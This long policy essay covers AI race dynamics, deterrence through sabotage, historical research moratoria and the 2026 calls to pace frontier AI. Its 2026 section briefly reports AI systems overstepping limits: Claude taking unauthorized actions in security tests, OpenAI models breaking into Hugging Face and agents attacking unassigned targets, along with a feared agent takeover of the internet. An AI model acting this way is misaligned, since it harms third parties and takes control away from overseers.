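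*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a standoff of this kind may develop by default. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a simple game between the United States and China and gets a similar result. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage.

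Critics doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in many small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that fully autonomous AI research would be a suitable red line and that even vague threats can deter. For example, American generals have warned that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be.

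A red line needn't be exact, but it may be very hard to see if it is set at the point where people stop making a real contribution to AI development. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and a foreign spy would struggle to tell when that point had been passed.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes poor visibility into rivals' AI progress its central objection to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that most projections give rivals months or years to notice autonomous research before it produces superintelligence. OpenAI's later disclosure of its Navier–Stokes result slightly supports the critics. At the time, the company had an internal model more capable than the one it was selling, so a government that judged it by its products would have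 underestimated it.

The strike also has to succeed, and Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Companies can rebuild data centers, too. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, showing that such buildings are easy to hit in a war, but stopping a superpower's AI industry would take much more than disabling a few of them.

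Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could work without permanently stopping a project, by delaying it and forcing the rival to spend money on protection instead of research. They note that the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile, and that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it. This last point is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that early, limited sabotage can show a rival it has crossed a line, because an anonymous failure in a data center would not convey that message well.

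An earlier RAND commentary raised what may be the hardest objection, that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. If sabotage works half the time, a state that goes ahead still has a 50% chance of success, while one that stops has none. The threat therefore deters only if the victim would lose more than the project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this, but say that threats aimed at the riskiest methods could still push a determined state towards safer ones. That seems plausible, but it is a much smaller benefit than preventing a bid for dominance.

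Wildeford and Delaney also worry about escalation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe non-nuclear attack on the United States, so China might decide that sabotaging an American AI project is riskier than letting it succeed.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centers to remain vulnerable, because hardening them would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr would instead disperse, conceal and defend them, and have both countries promise not to attack. His approach would make an attack less attractive if the data centers were already secure. But securing them would take years, and a rival that feared what would happen once they were secure would have a reason to strike before the work was finished.

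Mazarr expects fears of a rival's superintelligence to remain limited because he thinks it will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no moment at which one country suddenly becomes unbeatable. If he is right, states have little reason to launch a preventive attack. The case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is much stronger if a small lead can grow by itself.

### Does an early lead last?

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models when a lead in AGI would fade and when it would grow. In the model, a leader and a follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. These gaps tend to close as the follower copies the leader. But wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and better AI gets used more widely, so the lead can also grow.

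As long as the leader has enough hardware, and its AI doesn't improve itself, its lead grows if

β × ρ > λₓ × λ_z

β is how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI increases use. λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If both rates are 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the lead keeps growing.

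Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The gap eventually closed in roughly a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made the gap larger but had little effect on whether it closed.

These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values, so they are not probabilities. The most important value is the rate at which a lead in AI quality compounds, which ranged from −0.3 to 0.5. It was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. Of these, 1,942 (about 78%) ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development should therefore expect the follower to remain within reach, and the model provides no evidence against that doubt.

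Sytsma then let the follower take countermeasures once the leader's income was five times the follower's. One set of measures, which he calls full-stack denial, restricted the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure. Another set restricted where the leader could sell its AI. The table shows how often these measures prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have appeared.

| Follower's measures | AI progress feeds on itself | It doesn't |
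|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Restricting the leader's markets, strong | 1% | 19% |

The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs, so its exact figures are unreliable, but the difference between the columns is very large. When AI progress accelerated further AI progress, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began earlier, and rarely if it waited.

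A government that expects a rival's lead to fade has time to watch, copy and invest. If it expects the lead to grow by itself, it has a strong reason to act early, when it knows least about whether the claim is true. This raises the risk of a mistaken attack. The model doesn't include war, and it assumes that AGI works reliably and stays under control, so it can't show whether attacking would be wise. It does show why two governments might respond very differently to the same announcement.

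In August 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS recommended that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China built it first. It also recommended that the United States run an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China (CNAS 2026).

### What China did in 2025 and 2026

China has mostly acted as if it expects to catch up. Within days of the Stargate announcement in January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years for AI companies and their suppliers. In February, Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years.

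Chinese AI investments announced after Stargate may have had other causes. The Chinese government had set up a separate 60-billion-yuan AI investment fund four days before the Stargate announcement, and DeepSeek's success with R1 had given Chinese companies a good reason to invest regardless of what the Americans announced.

American export controls on chips probably influenced Chinese policy more than any claim about a model did. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that China had to master advanced chips and basic software for itself. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, aimed for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. It concentrated on getting people and businesses to use AI, and set no deadline for AGI. Premier Li Qiang had introduced the "AI Plus" slogan in March 2024, so the policy already existed when the plan was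 published.

By 2026 Chinese developers were still competing to build the best models, some months behind the Americans. But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them as competing in other areas too, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of what Beijing wanted. According to Mazarr, most accounts of official Chinese thinking say that experts there see the competition as gradual, and think using AI matters as much as having the best model. These experts also expect freely available models to win China influence abroad.

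None of these steps resembles Stalin's decree of August 1945. Chinese leaders may not believe American claims about AGI, or they may believe them and think that following closely is the better strategy. Mueller suggests in Kreps and colleagues' collection that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and use it more effectively. A country with that plan would concentrate on spying, since sabotage would set back the projects it hoped to copy. The distillation that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 would fit this strategy, although companies have commercial reasons to copy a rival whatever their government wants.

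A strategy of following the leader depends on seeing what the leader has built. Chinese companies could learn much more from models on public sale than from a withheld one such as Mythos. If the best American systems stay unreleased for longer, following will become harder, and China will have more reason to steal them or interfere with the projects that produce them.

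## When earlier technologies were halted after a breakthrough

Oppenheimer's committee failed to stop the hydrogen bomb, but in at least five cases since 1939, scientists or governments did halt a line of work soon after someone showed that it was possible or nearly possible. One of those halts collapsed within weeks, and another has lasted almost 30 years.

### Fission secrecy, 1939–40

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructs what happened next from letters, telegrams and interviews.

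Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst. By mid-March the Columbia physicists had measured about two neutrons per fission, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, and the group asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers.

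Szilard's friends then tried to recruit everyone else. Under their plan, physicists would keep sending papers to journals to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals wouldn't print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed, as did Niels Bohr, with some doubts.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. Joliot believed in open science, thought bombs were many years away and needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. He had also seen a mistaken press report that Americans had already announced his main result. Columbia gave up and released its papers after a few weeks. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate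 of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

A second attempt to restrict publication of fission research worked. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without noticing its connection to fission, and other physicists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a division of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send his committee every paper on fission before printing it. He promised authors that he would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates. Within weeks, and without government involvement, the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission.

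Secrecy may have affected the war. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor, and he reluctantly kept the figure secret. German physicists got the measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. American physicists had stopped publishing, but their research sped up. Their silence also revealed their work to Georgy Flyorov, prompting him to write to Stalin. The US government later took control of the bomb project and its secrecy, which it partly lifted in August 1945 by releasing an official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

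The two attempts were 14 months apart and involved many of the same people, but conditions had changed. By June 1940 France was falling to Germany, and scientists in Britain and Germany had already stopped publishing because of the war. Breit therefore had to persuade only Americans, who were much more frightened than in 1939. He also had an official position and the help of the editors who handled nearly every important paper. Weart thinks the French might have taken the first plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

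### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists didn't try anything similar for another 35 years. In June 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen had joined DNA carrying resistance to two different antibiotics. They had put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers.

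The Academy turned to Paul Berg of Stanford University. Berg had shelved his own experiment in 1971 after a colleague warned him that it might put genes from a tumor virus into bacteria that could live in people. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Other research in the field could continue with care.

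Scientists universally observed the voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, although nobody had the power to punish those who ignored it. Berg and Singer (1995) agree in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, but they had helped organize the moratorium, and nobody was inspecting laboratories. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons organization that later used genetic engineering. Western governments learned how large Biopreparat was only after one of its scientists defected in 1989.

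In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and ended a seven-month moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments by agreeing on strict precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in July 1976. The riskiest permitted experiments required airlocks and protective clothing. Others required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never wrote the guidelines into law, but the NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its money.

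The prospect of profit soon tested the guidelines. Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes the race to clone the insulin gene that followed. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat version using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the clones after discovering the breach and destroyed them only later. Genentech instead built an artificial gene, which the guidelines didn't restrict in the same way.

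The NIH began relaxing its rules on recombinant DNA research in late 1978. By 1995, Berg and Singer wrote, scientists had done millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. The precautions faded mostly because the danger turned out to be small, which nobody could have known when scientists paused some of the work in 1974.

### Human cloning after Dolly, 1997

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. She was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts. Nobody had cloned a person, but the same method might work on humans, and governments moved to stop human cloning before anyone could try it. Less than two weeks after the news broke, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private companies to hold off too.

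Nineteen European countries signed a treaty against cloning people in January 1998, and Britain passed its own law in 2001. The US Congress never passed a general ban because its members disagreed about whether to allow cloned embryos for research. The United Nations adopted a declaration in 2005, but it was not binding and 34 countries voted against it.

This patchwork has held for almost three decades. In December 2002 a company linked to a religious group that believes in extraterrestrials said it had produced a cloned baby, but never offered proof. Legal penalties are probably only part of the reason. Cloned animals often died young or had serious defects, few people wanted a cloned child, and Ian Wilmut, who led the work on Dolly, opposed cloning people.

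### Transmissible bird flu, 2012–13

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In late 2011 the public learned that two laboratories had made forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the work in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. A US government advisory board asked both to leave the details out of their papers.

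On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They still thought the research was valuable and could be done safely, and they wanted time to explain its benefits to the public. The pause lasted about a year. Meanwhile, the advisory board changed its mind about publication, and both papers came out in full, though the Dutch government first made Fouchier apply for an export license.

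The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, although those with American funding had to wait for new government rules. The pause had dealt with a political problem but had not settled the argument about safety. In October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the US government stopped paying for similar experiments on flu and two other viruses. It resumed funding in December 2017.

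### Gene-edited babies, 2018

By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it feasible to alter human embryos in ways their descendants would inherit. According to *Trust in Science*, scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s, first with informal discussions, then with a published call to ban certain uses, and then with a large conference. The conference, held in December 2015, declared that going ahead would be irresponsible until the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed.

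He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, and in March 2019 Berg was among 18 scientists and ethicists who called for a worldwide moratorium. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison that December, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021.

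Because He Jiankui kept the pregnancies secret, nobody could enforce the norm until he had broken it. His punishment seems to have deterred others. A Russian biologist announced similar plans in 2019, but Russian health officials called them premature and he didn't carry them out. The ban has no end date, though it may face more commercial pressure. In 2025 an American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

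### Comparing the five

| Case | Capable actors | Commercial value at the time | Military value | Ease of detection | Did the people doing the work see the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | A few laboratories | Nuclear power, but years away | Enormous, though many doubted it in 1939 | Easy for publication, hard for research | Szilard did; Fermi and Joliot mostly didn't until the war |
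| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories, and rising | Promising, but years away | Possible | Moderate, through papers and grants | Many did |
| Human cloning | Few at first | Small | Very small | Hard before a birth | Yes |
| Transmissible H5N1 | A few secure laboratories | Small | Possible, but hard to control | Moderate, through papers and grants | Mostly not; they were answering critics |
| Gene-edited babies | Many laboratories and clinics | Small, but growing | Very small | Hard before a birth | Most did; He didn't |

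Having few actors did not guarantee success. The 1939 pact failed even though it needed only a few laboratories, while many more observed the 1974 moratorium. One reason may be how much damage a single holdout could do. Once Joliot published, everyone had the information and the others had nothing left to protect. He Jiankui's experiment, by contrast, produced three children, including one born later, but the ban remained in place.

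AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises the concern that a rule most AI developers follow might not be enough if one powerful system could threaten the whole world. The danger from nuclear waste, by contrast, grows roughly with the number of power plants, so a rule that most people follow removes most of the danger.

The table doesn't show whether scientists already depended on someone who could say no, which seems to have mattered at least as much as the factors it lists. Breit had the cooperation of the journals. The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and had also funded both of the H5N1 laboratories. Doctors who want to implant an embryo usually need a license to practice. Szilard had no such power in 1939, and he could offer physicists little in return for not publishing. He later suggested paying young physicists extra for giving up publications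 they needed for their careers.

People also held back for longer when they believed the work was dangerous. The flu researchers, who mostly thought their work was safe, resumed it as soon as they reasonably could. But these five cases are famous largely because somebody tried to stop, so we can't infer from them how often scientists carry on without hesitating.

### Have societies often declined valuable technologies?

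Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people who call AI unstoppable have misread history. Concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified food and much of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, she notes, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have also avoided human cloning without much formal coordination. Even when nobody objects to an invention, the economic pressure to develop it can be weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

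AI Impacts, the research group Grace co-founded, later studied three cases more closely and found that a lot of money was at stake. Geoengineering, for example, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. But no company could collect most of that money, which AI Impacts considers the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show people resisting strong temptation. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering only as a plausible example that the group hadn't investigated.

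The usual objection to Grace is that few of the technologies on her list offered commercial or military incentives comparable to AI's. Matthijs Maas, who is sympathetic to her view, largely accepts this in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He describes dozens of abandoned projects, from nuclear-powered aircraft to weather weapons, and thinks people underestimate restraint because they forget what nobody built. But he finds that restraint was easier when a technology would take many years to pay off and earn nothing in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are absent or weaker for AI. One contributor to the online discussion *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly compares AI with nuclear power, pointing out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year.

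Nuclear weapons are Maas's best evidence that states sometimes hold back from a technology despite its military value. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they began or considered. But many of those states could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, and neither superpower gave up its own arsenal.

The five cases support Grace's point that scientists can stop, sometimes quickly and without a treaty, and that rules can change what even an ambitious company does, as they did at Genentech. But they also support the objection, because nobody gave up a product that was already earning large sums, and in the only case with obvious military importance, fission, the physicists kept working and hid their results to help their own side.

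### When a race is worth joining

Grace also questions whether AI is an arms race in the first place. In one of her games, two players each have ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one unit. If either of them builds, there is a chance p that both lose everything. If they survive and only one has built, the builder takes the other's ten units. Building alone is therefore worth

−1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 20p

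If neither player builds, both get zero, so going first is worthwhile only when p is below 45%. A player who stays out while the other builds loses ten units either way, but one who joins in loses 1 + 10p, which is less than ten when p is below 90%.

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Build alone | Both build | Stay out while the other builds | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −2 | −10 | Always build |
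| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do what the other player does |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Never build |

Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%, which would roughly match the top row. But she chose the payoffs for simplicity, and extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the cost of a project. If a disaster meant losing 1,000 units instead of ten, going first would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster was below about 0.9%.

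The threshold for joining a rival who has already started would still be 90%, because a second builder adds no danger in this game. A real second project probably would add some, so the true threshold should be lower. Still, fear of a disaster is a much better reason not to start a project than to stop one when a rival will continue. Joliot was in a similar position in 1939, when he expected others to publish regardless of what he did.

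In a more detailed model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between speed and safety, and assumes that half of one side's safety work also protects the other. With some plausible numbers, a side whose rival puts all its effort into speed does best by working only on safety. That result depends on the rival using the safety research.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium serves a state's own interest once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough compared with the other stakes. It argues that this point may be closer than most people assume, citing opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023. That evidence is fairly weak, since signing the declaration didn't require any government to give anything up.

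### Which conditions hold for AI in 2026

The condition that holds best is that people doing the work see the danger, since both Amodei and Altman have called for slower development. The number of actors is also fairly favorable. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, although Chinese developers are just months behind and open-weight models spread quickly. The prospects for detection are mixed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring advanced chips, which is feasible largely because few factories make them, but it warns that better algorithms could greatly reduce the computing power a developer needs. AI Impacts points out that a data center training a dangerous model may also look much like one updating a search engine. The commercial and military conditions don't hold at all, because investors already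 value AI developers very highly and both the American and Chinese governments consider AI important to their security. The developers also don't depend on a single funder the way the gene-splicers depended on the NIH. The closest equivalent to Breit's journal editors may therefore be the companies that make and sell the chips, but they earn more if development continues.

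## The 2026 calls to slow AI development and what followed

The first widely noticed call for a pause in AI development came mostly from people outside the companies that would have had to pause. In September 2026, the leaders of several of those companies called for slower progress, though not a halt. By early December, Anthropic had delayed a training run, OpenAI had canceled a release, and both had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

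### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI introduced GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

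No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 during those six months, but only because rivals needed longer to catch up, so the lack of releases doesn't show that the letter worked.

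### Anthropic's June report

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic based its case for being able to slow AI development largely on how fast its own models were improving. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, could reliably complete tasks that take a person four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released less than two years later, could complete tasks that take 12 hours. The time it took for task length to double had fallen from seven months in March 2025 to four months, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. If the trend held, models could complete tasks that take a skilled person days by the end of 2026.

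Anthropic also gave a reason why the trend might not lead to runaway progress. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts become the bottleneck. If AI did four-fifths of a research project instantly, the remaining fifth would take as long as before, so the whole project would go only five times faster.

Three days after confidentially filing to sell shares, Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out. The article accepts that Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the report, is sincere, but complains that he keeps arriving at the same concern while competition keeps him from acting on it alone.

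### The employees' letter

In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. He told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for its new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

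The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google's vice president for AI safety, and Amodei. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because none existed, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

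John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Yudkowsky had expected that no signal would establish common knowledge of AGI's arrival. The statement, with over a thousand signatories, comes closer than anything in his essay, but it only established common knowledge of a worry about automated research.

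Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had taken unauthorized actions during security tests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Anthropic had already paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This is a better design than a fixed-length pause because it ends when the work is finished. But Anthropic set the criteria itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

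### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on Saturday 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

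His plan had three steps, which developers and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
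- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei stressed that pacing didn't mean halting training, and that progress would still seem fast.

He also explained why he thought a pause had made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people very well, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he thought an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the signatories of 2023 also wanted time to build rules and institutions, which didn't require better models. Three years later, the employees were still asking the government to help develop ways of pacing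 AI.

Other leaders responded quickly, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour of the essay's appearance, and at two and a half hours Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Of the three, only Altman soon made a specific commitment, promising to match Anthropic on access for evaluators. Chipmakers' shares fell on the Monday.

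### Washington's response

President Trump opposed a slowdown. When reporters asked him that Sunday whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that wouldn't happen, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

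David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was either "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favor, or an election-season stunt.

Some members of Congress were already pressing House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to act on AI before the November midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. By the end of November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions were building. Amodei was still proposing what a federal law should contain, so the most visible federal response so far was voluntary.

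On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. The companies endorsed "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these measures as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

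The accord referred vaguely to future laws or regulations but set no limit on the speed of development. OpenAI unveiled a new personal assistant and other products the same day.

### Trump, Xi and China

Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was reacting with the same kind of alarm as the American executives. But the two governments had already been planning to talk. According to a July report summarized in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Treasury Secretary Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the negotiators to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, which suggests that agreement on limits was still some way off.

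After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, both governments confirmed that they would open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said the technology must develop under human control, but describes the summit as short on breakthroughs. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) adds that the governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

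Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't slow anyone's research. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in June 1963 without giving up any weapons, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. There was little sign that a similar agreement on AI would follow. By 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

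### Could the companies legally agree?

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, a court might see the agreement as an illegal restraint of trade, whatever their reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

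*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised in June. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) had argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. Amodei likewise wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

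Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private pact between AI companies to slow down, but it doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The government could also remove much of the obstacle to a pact. The Defense Production Act lets it sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

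### The prisoner's dilemma

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the employees' letter, wrote that going slower would help everyone but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

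| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

A law can change the payoffs directly. Suppose the government fines any developer that races, and the fine is worth 2 points:

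| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

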